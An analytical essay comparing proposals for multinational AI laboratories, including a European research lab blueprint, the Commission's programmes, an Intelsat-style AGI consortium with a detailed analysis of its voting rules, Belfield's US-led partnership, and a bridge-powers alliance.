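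A researcher could answer an open call for proposals or apply under a theme set by the laboratory. Her idea would have to fit the laboratory's mission, promise a very large payoff, and be something that universities and companies were unlikely to do by themselves. A project to catch software bugs, for example, might struggle to meet the last requirement, since general-purpose models already catch them. A high risk of failure would not count against her, because the proposal would require only about one programme in ten to reach its goal. The Director of Research would apparently make the initial selection, with advice from a board of independent experts.

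If she succeeded, she would become a programme director on probation. She would have three months to turn her idea into a plan with a strategy, checkpoints, measures of success and an estimate of the resources she needed. The Director of Research would appoint a panel of specialists to help her. She would then defend the plan before the laboratory's leaders and outside experts. The panel would recommend whether to approve it, and the leaders would decide.

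Petropoulos and colleagues take this procedure from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It puts most of the scrutiny at the start, so that programme directors can later award grants and choose partners with little paperwork. One flaw is that the panel would be judging a plan it had spent three months helping to write.

After a programme is approved, the leaders would place it in a security tier. A programme to build a system that repairs software flaws would probably go in the upper tier, because the system could also help attackers find those flaws. Upper-tier programmes would nearly always use an in-house team at a secure site, with very little outside collaboration. Less sensitive programmes, perhaps on how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, would normally be distributed among partner institutions across Europe. Some low-risk projects would also have in-house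 teams because the work needs daily collaboration. The distributed programmes would bring research money to many countries, which should make it politically easier to choose the best location for the secure site.

Each programme would last five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed checkpoints. If the compute behind frontier language models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be over 3,000 times higher in five years, and a plan that looked ambitious during the incubation period could be obsolete before the programme ends. The reviews would therefore have to be real opportunities to change or stop a programme. The first programmes would also outlast the initial three-year budget, and the authors acknowledge that governments would have to commit money for longer. The programmes would probably outlast the laboratory's first chips too, which the authors expect to last about four years.

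Programmes would compete for compute under four headings: foundational research, scaling up promising methods, applications and hardware. The leaders could divide resources among these as they saw fit, but at least 25% of both compute and staff spending would have to go to foundational research. This minimum is meant to keep money from shifting towards quick results. On the figures above, a quarter of the compute would be equivalent to nearly 400,000 H100s, a large amount for research on understanding AI and making it reliable.

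But the floor may be easy to evade. A programme can belong to more than one category, so the leaders could train a large commercial model and count part of the cost as research into reliable reasoning. Independent experts would audit the laboratory and publish some of their findings, but they could enforce the floor only if the founders first agreed on what counts as foundational.

### Three ways to release a model

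When a programme ends, the laboratory would try to get its results into use. Petropoulos and colleagues propose three stages for its most advanced models, adapted from work by the Centre for the Governance of AI. At first the laboratory would publish its models' weights so that small companies could build on them without paying for training. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved firms in return for funding. For models that raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights, and its own product team would give customers online access to the models.

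The blueprint leaves it to a separate Safety and Security Framework to set the thresholds for moving from one stage to the next. The framework could, for instance, require stronger protection once a model reached a given level of skill in synthetic biology. The laboratory's leaders would write it with a board of outside experts, and the member governments would approve it.

Licensing looks like the riskiest of the three arrangements. Every licensed firm would hold a copy of something the laboratory considered too dangerous to publish, and a thief would need to break into only the least secure firm. Online access avoids this risk and could earn more than the programmes cost, leaving a surplus for the member countries to share. But it would also make the laboratory compete with the companies meant to build on its work, and the authors treat it as a last resort.

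### The boards and their votes

Three boards and a small executive would run the laboratory. The Member Representative Board would be the highest authority, with one political representative from each member country and possibly a seat for the European Commission to break ties. Each government would nominate its representative, but the appointment would need supermajority approval. The board would appoint and dismiss the Executive Director, set the terms of membership, and approve major decisions on scaling up programmes and releasing models. It would receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily operations.

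Votes on this board could be partly weighted by each country's investment, with a weighted supermajority required for major decisions. Strategic decisions, such as admitting new members, might need supermajorities of both the founding members and the full membership. The blueprint leaves the exact thresholds to negotiation. If votes were proportional to investment and the threshold were two thirds, a country that paid 35% of the costs could block any major decision alone, but it would need allies if investment had only a small weighting.

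The two other boards would consist of independent experts and have mostly advisory powers. The Mission Alignment Board would advise on the choice of programmes, audit the laboratory, and write a plan for changing its governance as AI becomes more capable. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on scaling and release, and check that the laboratory followed its safety framework. Companies could also advise, but would have no executive role.

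An Executive Director and four other directors, for research, infrastructure, security and operations, would make most decisions about compute. The Executive Director would appoint the other four and could overrule or dismiss them. Petropoulos and colleagues want to concentrate authority in this way because countries with a say over programme funding might favour their own industries. Their model is the European Space Agency, where a council of governments sets strategy and a director general runs the organisation.

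Separating strategy from operations is harder for AI than for most research because a single training run can involve both. A run that cost a billion euros and produced a dangerous model would plainly be a matter for governments. The blueprint assigns major scaling decisions to them, but it does not define "major" or give anyone a specific power to halt a run already under way. The Executive Director could presumably halt one, and the governments could do so indirectly by replacing the director, though that might take longer than the run.

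Full membership would initially be open to countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada; an Oxford-led blueprint is also aimed at countries outside the United States and China. Partial members would pay less and have access only to lower-security work. Other members could suspend a member's voting rights or expel it for serious misconduct, such as passing on technology without permission. These rules would not apply to outsiders such as American companies, which could train whatever they liked. The laboratory could influence them only by offering something better or safer.

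### The European Commission's version

In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since described several of its programmes as akin to one. A year later Hoos and Irgens accused it of playing with words. CAIRNE had identified six reasons for CERN's success, and they saw little trace of them in the Commission's plans:

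- an international treaty
- independence from industry and from any single government, with public funding only
- a governing body on which scientists sit beside politicians
- large and stable funding over decades
- a single place where people and equipment come together
- visiting researchers who take what they learn back to their home countries

The Commission has mainly offered supercomputers around Europe and research grants. Hoos and Irgens want a group of EU members and like-minded countries to found a laboratory themselves.

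They are right about the difference, but the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would fail several of these tests too.

| | CERN | The 2025 blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | International treaty | A joint undertaking, which is a partnership under EU law |
| Money | Public only | Mostly public, with contributions from companies and income from licences and spare compute |
| Governing body | A political and a scientific delegate from each member | A political representative from each member, with scientists as advisers |
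| Votes | One per member, simple majority | Partly weighted by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions |

Petropoulos and colleagues rejected a treaty because it would take too long. They point out that EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. A treaty would be more durable, though. CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding, while a laboratory that depends on EU budgets and corporate partners could lose its money much sooner. Speed still seems the better choice at the start, because AI would be very different by the time a laboratory that took five years to negotiate opened. However, EuroHPC has struggled to recruit. It had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 and partly blamed a shortage of specialists, whom an AI laboratory would need in much larger numbers.

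The Commission's programmes do provide compute. By Juijn and colleagues' count, the eight EuroHPC supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, most of them from older generations, while Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The AI factories, the EU's network of AI data centres, add newer machines and support for start-ups and researchers. Petropoulos and colleagues describe rules that capped investment in compute at €400 million per factory. The planned gigafactories would be far larger. The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos writes in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026) that the EU expects its €10 billion of public support for them to attract at least €20 billion more.

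Different bodies control access to the supercomputers and the gigafactories. Under EuroHPC's 2021 founding regulation, the EU's share of a supercomputer's time corresponds to its share of the cost, up to half. EuroHPC invites applications for that time and awards it after independent experts have assessed them. The countries that host or co-finance the machine allocate the rest. At the gigafactories, companies will probably choose most of the customers, since the tender calls for a market-driven model.

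RAISE, the EU's Resource for AI Science in Europe, is another attempt to pool resources for researchers. Hoos and Irgens dismiss the Commission's AI-for-science plans as largely a bundle of funding calls under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in which outside experts score the applications and the Commission awards the money. The Centre for Future Generations has urged the Commission to combine centralised and decentralised research in RAISE, as the Centre's own blueprint does. These arrangements determine who gets machine time or a grant, but nobody in the system is responsible for deciding what Europe as a whole should build.

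The new European Future AI Initiative comes closer to what Hoos and Irgens asked for, because it is a laboratory with a research agenda. It still isn't a CERN by their definition, because it has no treaty and private partners are providing most of its starting budget. If the GPU-hours that governments plan to contribute to the initiative come from H100s, the blueprint's laboratory would have had more than 100 times as much compute.

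### Laboratories for understanding AI and for using it

Two other campaigns use CERN's name for purposes further from AGI. The Nobel-winning physicist Giorgio Parisi wants a European centre that would explain how AI works. His manifesto with the mathematical physicist Pierluigi Contucci, *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), compares this research to thermodynamics, which gave engineers a theory of the steam engine. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

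The centre would have a small permanent staff, medium-term fellows and visiting scientists. It would try to develop models that need less data and compute, particularly in fields where Europe is strong, such as robotics and medicine. Representatives of its funders and partners would sit with scientists on a governing board, advised by an independent scientific board. The manifesto promises "open calls and merit-based selection", but does not specify whether this applies to research projects, staff or both. The centre's funding would come from diverse sources, so this centre would also depart from CERN's rule of public money only.

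Parisi continued the campaign at a debate in Rome in February 2026, where he argued that AI research had moved from public institutions to companies and that democratic oversight had declined as a result. He also wanted the centre to study the human brain as a guide to better models. The Accademia dei Lincei, the Italian national academy of sciences that hosted the debate, reported that the research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, fully supported the proposal. A conference in Gubbio took it up in September, with aims that included narrowing Europe's gap with the United States and China, according to Umbria24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

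That aim is hard to reconcile with a centre devoted to theory. The manifesto itself calls for Europe to match the state of the art elsewhere, and its list of research topics includes systems that improve themselves. Understanding AI is still the priority, and the signatories do not make building AGI a goal. But someone who wanted to use the centre to build AGI could find support in the text. A good theory of how AI works would probably help people build more powerful systems as well as safer ones.

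Koukoulopoulos, who works in Montreal, is mainly concerned with who gets to use AI. He published his proposal in September 2026, soon after OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He fears that science will split into two tiers, with the best tools reserved for people AI companies employ or choose to work with. Scientists also need assurance that a company's models will not absorb the unpublished ideas they type into them. He cites the mathematician Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving a record on the gaps between prime numbers before AI-assisted teams beat her result within days.

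Koukoulopoulos proposes publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Every researcher would get basic access for free and could apply for large amounts of compute or teams of AI agents. He suggests that Canada and the EU build it together, since both are already spending public money on compute. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years, up to half of it for public supercomputers. He does not want to stop companies from doing science with their own models. He would judge the project by what researchers could do with it, whether or not it produced AGI.

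In practice he may not be able to avoid the question. A public service can offer frontier AI only if someone has trained a frontier model, which requires hundreds of thousands of chips and much the same research that AGI developers are doing. Governments could license a model from a company and run it on public machines. This would cost less than training one and keep scientists' unpublished work out of the company's hands. But the company would decide which model to license and could keep its best one for itself, as OpenAI did with the model that solved Navier–Stokes.

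## A government joint venture modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat was an organisation of governments that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Unlike CERN, it gave its members votes in proportion to their use of the network, so the United States began with a majority. Other governments still joined, which encourages some supporters of a joint AGI project because they doubt the United States would enter one in which other countries could outvote it.

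The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argued for the comparison in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In January 2026, Forethought published MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", which includes a draft treaty. The draft's voting rules are precise enough to test with numbers, but the results depend heavily on a point the draft leaves open.

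### How the United States came to share its satellites

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first person into space in April 1961. The United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to a global satellite network in the same speech that set the goal of a Moon landing. His government hoped that serving poorer countries would help keep them from becoming communist.

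American officials also wanted to forestall a satellite network planned by AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States. AT&T's satellites would have flown in medium orbits, needed expensive ground stations and mostly linked rich countries. The government preferred satellites that stay above the same region of the Earth, because poorer countries and army units could use them with simpler equipment. MacAskill and Hadshar see this as evidence that founding a joint project is a chance to choose which version of a technology gets built.

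In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up the network with other nations. Telecommunications carriers owned half its shares and the public owned the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Within a month, officials had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. They expected those countries to demand one vote each and feared the Soviet Union would cause delays.

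European governments negotiated as a bloc. They considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after the American law, and Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, the following April. Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, although the agreement's target for basic global coverage was late 1967.

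### Votes based on telephone traffic

Under the interim agreement, a committee of the members governed Intelsat. Each member had a quota, a percentage that determined its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

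The initial American share was 61.0% in the treaty text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). MacAskill and Hadshar give 60.1%, but the 19 quotas add up to 100% only with 61.0%. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion to make room. This kept the American share from falling below about 50.5%.

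| Member | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Twelve smaller European members together | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Newcomers together | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee had to seek unanimity. If that failed, a simple majority could decide most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. For 14 kinds of decision, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5. These included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the price of using the network. None of them could pass without the United States, because the other members together had only 39 votes. The United States also needed some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had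 only 8.5 votes.

If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for some of the decisions needed to get the network running: the type of satellite, budget items, contracts and launches. That was exactly the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could delay a launch contract for two months but not block it permanently if those three countries sided with the Americans. Once newcomers had diluted everyone's quota, the three might have needed a fourth partner.

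MacAskill and Hadshar report that the committee made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules probably still mattered, because members who can predict the result of a vote have little reason to insist on holding one.

COMSAT managed the network and cast the American votes, but it contracted other companies to develop the technology. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. This was one of the 14 protected decisions, so COMSAT could not award a large contract to an American manufacturer on American votes alone. The best bid was supposed to win. If bids were equally good, the committee and COMSAT were to spread the work among member countries roughly in line with their quotas. Members could use inventions from this work without paying royalties.

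The interim agreement also had a rule for allocating the satellites' capacity, the nearest equivalent to allocating compute. According to the UK Foreign Office text, the committee first had to approve each ground station. It would then give the station as much capacity as its users had requested, where feasible, with "due consideration" for the quotas of the members it served. Users paid a standard charge per unit. A country with a small quota could therefore get service without having to justify its calls to the committee.

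### How American control ended

The founders had promised to negotiate permanent rules later. Europe accepted American dominance at the start in return for this promise, since everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. Talks began in 1969 and produced the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979.

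Under the new rules, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much their country used the network. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes. A proposal could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three allies to stop a proposal from passing the second way.

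Intelsat's monopoly weakened as well. The interim arrangements had not allowed regional systems, but the 1971 agreement let members set up separate international networks if they consulted Intelsat first. Intelsat's assembly, in which each country had one vote, would assess whether a new network might cause technical interference or "significant economic harm", but could only make recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

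At first the United States could also protect the monopoly because it controlled all the Western rockets that could launch such satellites. In 1965 it prohibited launches of rival communications satellites from its territory. Europe had its own launcher by 1979 and its own regional satellite network by 1982, and President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. Transatlantic fibre-optic cables followed in 1988. With the Cold War over and prices falling, rich countries lost interest in supporting a shared network, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. SES, a satellite operator in Luxembourg, has since bought it (SES, 2025).

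For AI, advanced chips are the obvious counterpart to rockets. A consortium could keep its monopoly as long as its members controlled the chip supply, but the legal ban alone would probably not survive once outsiders could make comparable chips.

### The case for copying it

MacAskill and Hadshar's main claim is that Intelsat proves several governments can quickly build something of great commercial and strategic value together. Intelsat had global coverage five years after its founding and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started only in 1971 and stayed small.

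Intelsat is good evidence that governments can share a satellite system, but weaker evidence that they could build AGI together. Engineers already knew how to make communications satellites in 1964, and COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before the Intelsat agreement existed. An AGI consortium would have to do research whose outcome nobody can predict, and its members would need to agree on what to do if the result was dangerous.

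MacAskill and Hadshar also point out that the United States could have built the network alone. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, and demand for its shares exceeded supply. The government still chose partners, because a network imposed on the world would have been poor propaganda and because other countries had to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations. The allies gained access to the technology and some say in how the network operated. On this view, a leading country may share control out of self-interest, even when nobody can force it to.

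MacAskill and Hadshar also consider the order of negotiation important. A small group can agree faster than a large one, and governments accept unfavourable terms more easily if the terms will expire. Under Intelsat, the Americans gave up some later influence in return for control over the early choices. This worked partly because satellites wear out, so later members could still change the network. But the company or country that leads when AGI arrives might extend its lead. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States would be less willing to make the same trade if it expected its dominance to grow.

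They concede four main differences between satellites and AGI.

- The benefits of AGI could be vastly larger. Allies might accept a small share of the project more readily, but the question of what non-members get would be more urgent.
- Its military uses would matter much more, which would make governments reluctant to share the technology.
- Governments had developed many of the early satellites and all of the rockets, while private companies lead AI development and own nearly all of the chips.
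- The United States depends on its allies for AI hardware, particularly on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Allies could therefore ask for more, and the negotiations might take longer.

MacAskill and Hadshar do not think these differences undermine the model. The military difference seems the most serious. Armed forces built their own classified satellite networks, so Intelsat's members could share a civilian one without giving away military secrets. The civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI cannot be separated as cleanly, because the same model could improve a hospital's software and plan a cyberattack. To address this, they propose limiting full technological access to a small group of founders, perhaps only countries that already share intelligence.

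### MacAskill's plan for AGI

MacAskill's plan has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The plan adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China might join as an ordinary member. He admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

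The plan gives the other founders a say over a few decisions and leaves daily business to the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls this the core idea, since it should make the project more acceptable to the Americans and less bureaucratic. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress, from a line of research he does not expect to continue, and is sure that many of the details are wrong. He has also become more hesitant about international projects since first writing it, partly because he now thinks companies are more likely to make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

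Like COMSAT, the organisation would contract out the work to one or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as the companies would otherwise attempt. If the frontier is about 10^27 FLOP, that means runs of up to 10^28 FLOP. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would accept that in exchange for a lead long enough to let the developers slow down at dangerous moments. The organisation would own the resulting models and eventually build superintelligence.

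The founders would pay in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States, with 52% of the equity, would owe $520 billion of that, and the other eight founders, with 15% between them, would owe $150 billion. Investors could buy another 23%. The remaining 10% is for countries in good standing, apparently without payment, so someone else would have to pay the last $100 billion.

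Member countries would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the organisation's approval. That limit is close to the compute used in today's largest training runs, so companies could continue at roughly their present scale but would need approval to train much larger models. The organisation could change the threshold as training methods improved.

An approved outside run would also need oversight to check that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. MacAskill singles out this ability because AI that improves AI could make progress extremely fast. Forethought sees selective limits as a way to let useful work continue and gain industry support, but is unsure whether they are technically feasible. That doubt is reasonable, because a model that is good at programming and mathematics is already useful for AI research.

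Half of the organisation's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill mainly worries that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists. He suspects that it would refuse this arrangement, and suggests a milder one in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The plan does not specify whether one government could use the kill switches by itself. If it could, New Zealand would have as much power to halt a run as the United States. If not, the governments would need a voting rule for emergencies, which the plan lacks.

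If engineers find a way, the model weights would be encrypted and split among the nine founders, at least six of whom would have to cooperate to unlock them. Standard cryptographic methods can divide a key into nine pieces so that any six restore it and any five reveal nothing. Under a simple version of this rule, the United States could not unlock the weights alone, but six other founders could unlock them without it. This does not settle whether such locks would work against the country that hosts half of the machines.

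### Terms for countries outside

Countries that do not join could still be in "good standing" if they verifiably refrained from unauthorised training above the threshold and did not attack members, for instance through hacking. Forethought lists what they would get in return:

- paid online access to some of the organisation's models, and the right to trade in products developed with AI
- a share of the profits
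- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty
- a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable

Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. These terms give governments a reason to obey the limit even if they have no hope of influencing the project.

Half of the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing is divided equally among them, and the other half is divided by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9% and Iceland less than 0.03%. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so no country would gain one through its reserved share.

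MacAskill's plan also restricts who can buy chips, and this less prominent rule may matter more than the threshold for large training runs. The draft treaty lists the ability to buy frontier chips, "H100s or better", as a benefit for members but not for countries in good standing. A Brazilian university could therefore be unable to buy an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, even for a project far too small to need approval. It would have to rent computing power from a member country or use the organisation's models online.

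### Who could reach two thirds

Votes are proportional to equity. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52%, could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds. All nine founders together hold 67%, just above that threshold, and no coalition can reach it without the United States. This resembles Intelsat's interim rules, under which the United States could block any decision but needed some allies to pass important ones.

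However, companies may buy equity without receiving votes, and Forethought does not specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% that is for sale and the two-thirds rule applied only to the other 77%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision alone. MacAskill does not make this calculation, but it uses only his figures. The United States would have the same majority on the first day if unsold shares did not count, because MacAskill wants to sell the 23% in stages.

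The draft also leaves unclear whether the reserved shares carry votes. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, which suggests that non-members in good standing would hold equity but not vote.

| Shares that count towards the total | Total | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity, including shares without votes | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Everything except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
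| The founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The first row has the opposite problem if companies own the 23% and the reserved shares cannot vote. Only the founders could then vote, and they would hold 67 of the 100 percentage points and need 66.7 to pass a major decision. Any founder with more than about a third of a point could therefore block one. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would have nearly 1.9 points and therefore a veto. The same equity could thus give the United States complete control or let New Zealand stop the release of a model.

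One sentence in the treaty could remove the ambiguity. Intelsat's 1971 agreement defined two thirds as a share of the votes of all members represented on the board, and its 40% cap kept a large user from reaching that level alone. But copying the cap would also end American control of ordinary decisions, and that control is MacAskill's main reason for expecting the United States to join. A narrower solution would be to require several other founders to consent to major decisions, whatever the vote count. His summary of the plan includes such a condition, but the draft treaty does not.

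### Differences between the summary and the draft treaty

The two versions appear in the same publication and may differ only because the proposal is unfinished, but the differences would have large effects in practice.

| Question | Summary of the plan | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| May members allow frontier training outside the project? | No, they agree to ban it | Yes, above 10^27 FLOP with approval and oversight |
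| What does a major decision need? | Two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders | Two thirds of the votes |
| How are the founders protected against a seizure of the project? | Kill switches and divided model weights | No clause on either |

With nine founders, the summary's condition means that six must agree. The United States would need five partners even if it held two thirds of the votes, and any four founders could block a decision. Without this condition, the vote count would be the only protection. If the total were 77, the United States alone could amend the treaty, declare that another country was no longer in good standing, or decide when to release a model's weights.

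The rule on outside training matters most for access to compute. Under the summary's ban there would be nothing to authorise. Under the treaty, someone must decide which companies may exceed the threshold, and MacAskill's list of major decisions does not mention this. The list covers, among other things:

- the choice of a company to develop AGI
- limits on the values that developers give the AI, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country
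- the release of models and their weights
- the admission of members
- enforcement of the organisation's agreements

Changing the threshold is not on the list either. It might count as an amendment to the treaty, which would need two thirds, but the draft expressly lets the organisation set the threshold. The draft introduces the list with "include", so the founders could add to it. As the draft is written, a simple majority may be enough to approve an outside run and to change the threshold.

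If so, the United States could decide alone which training runs to authorise. For example, if a German company and an American one both applied to train a model with 3×10^27 FLOP, the American government could use its 52% to approve its own company and refuse the German one, even if all eight other founders objected. It could also raise the threshold to 5×10^27 FLOP so that neither company needed permission.

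Enforcement would be harder than approval. Punishing a company or country for breaking the rules is a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes, and no coalition can reach that share without the United States. An American company that trained an unauthorised model would therefore face penalties only if its own government agreed. Making authorisations and threshold changes major decisions too would correct part of this imbalance, but punishing American violations would still require American consent unless the United States lost its vote in cases about its own companies.

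The draft also covers allocation less fully than the 1964 satellite agreement did. Intelsat's members could predict how much capacity they would get, because the committee had to consider requests and quotas. MacAskill's draft specifies where the compute would be and who would own the models, but has no rule for dividing chip-hours among training, safety research and members' needs. The contracted company would presumably propose a plan, and a simple majority could approve it. The only relevant safeguard is a scaling policy, which would need a supermajority and would set the safety measures required before developers move to more capable models.

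Even the permanent settlement might come too late to help the other founders. The draft is interim and would last until five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the network was still growing and Europe was catching up. Under the draft, the other founders might have to wait until the most important choices had already been made.

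### Belfield's American-led partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a similar project without even a nominal shared vote. His US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership is the last of four institutions proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would bring together the American government, allied democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike MacAskill, Belfield includes Taiwan and thinks Chinese membership is neither feasible nor desirable.

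Belfield considers CERN a poor comparison because of AI's military importance. Intelsat is on his list of precedents, but he prefers the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States led it, a private company was the main contractor, and allies joined at one of three levels. A country's level reflected what it paid and affected how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could seek and when it got its aircraft. He adds that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

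Belfield considers several ways of voting, including unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by funding. He expects the United States to reject them all, since each could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. The American government would more probably make the decisions after informing or consulting the other members. Allies and companies could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later and withdraw. Belfield thinks this would still be better than a secret national project, because officials would have to explain their plans to partners who could leave.

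The data centres would be in the United States, and its security agencies would protect them. The partners would start with a pilot project and order the next generation of chips for it in advance. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Allies could therefore reconsider regularly, whereas MacAskill's plan lets them do so only through its staged sale of shares.

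Belfield would have manufacturers sell the most advanced chips first, and perhaps exclusively, to the partnership for a set period. Once the partnership moved on to the next generation, it could sell or transfer the older chips to licensed organisations in the member countries. The proposal would not ban frontier training elsewhere. A private developer could join the partnership, build on its models or train smaller ones of its own.

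The people who allocated new chips would, in effect, decide who could work at the frontier. A company would find this decision harder to challenge than a formal refusal, because there would be no application and no ruling to appeal. But the method would take time to work. SpaceXAI would still own its Colossus 2 data centre and could keep training very large models there while the partnership bought newer chips.

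The partnership could give members online access to finished models from its own data centres, or it could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to national power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous purposes.

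Belfield compares the partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one. He ranks it best for legitimacy, safety, peaceful relations and protection against misuse, second to a national project for security, and worst for feasibility. He concedes that it would concentrate power further, by reducing perhaps four frontier projects to one, and would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts. Those are American institutions, so citizens of allied countries would have no direct part in that oversight.

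If MacAskill's treaty is read as giving the United States two thirds of the votes, the two designs leave other governments in much the same position. Their influence would depend less on their votes than on what they could withhold. The Netherlands could threaten to restrict chipmaking machines, and Taiwan chips, neither of which the United States could quickly replace. Canada could withdraw its money, researchers and electricity, but in Belfield's version any chips it had helped to buy would still be in American data centres.

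## A partnership of countries outside the United States and China

In the American-led designs, countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada would be junior partners. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such countries build frontier models together, without the United States or China. It calls the potential members "bridge powers", meaning countries with AI researchers, data and computers, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting of the memo, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Holger Hoos.

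The partnership would compete with American and Chinese developers. It could halt its own training runs but could not authorise, forbid or halt anyone else's. Its founders would therefore need neither the leading countries' consent nor inspectors in foreign data centres, which makes it much easier to start than MAGIC.

### Dependence or weakness

A country that cannot build frontier AI can buy it from abroad. Abecassis and colleagues call the result dependency, because the supplier could copy sensitive data, hold back its best models or cut off the service. This is a particular concern for public services such as tax collection, because citizens can't switch providers the way a company can switch AI suppliers. A country could instead limit its use of foreign AI. The memo calls this weakness, because the country's firms would become less productive than their competitors and its armed forces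 might face AI-assisted cyberattacks they could not stop.

According to the memo, open models, whose weights anyone can download, may not solve the problem. Their licences can restrict military use, and governments will probably stop companies from publishing weights once the models could help people build weapons. The memo is less clear about how far behind these models are. One passage puts the lag at three months for certain abilities, while a table puts it at more than six.

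The choice is probably less stark than the memo suggests. A government could buy American models for most work and keep an older open model on its own computers for defence and emergencies. This would cost far less than building a frontier laboratory, but the compromise gets worse as the gap between open and closed models grows.

Some governments now take the risk of losing access more seriously. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* links Canada's policy to a trade war with the United States and to the "Mythos kill-switch" moment, which concerned access to Anthropic's most capable models.

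### Who has the chips

In October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues compared countries using Epoch AI's database of computing clusters. The last column below, added here, shows how long a run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the late-2026 frontier, would take if every chip worked on it at 40% of peak speed.

| | Compute in October 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Time for a run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 27 days |
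| China | 231,000 | 4 months |
| Rest of the G7 | 79,000 | 1 year |

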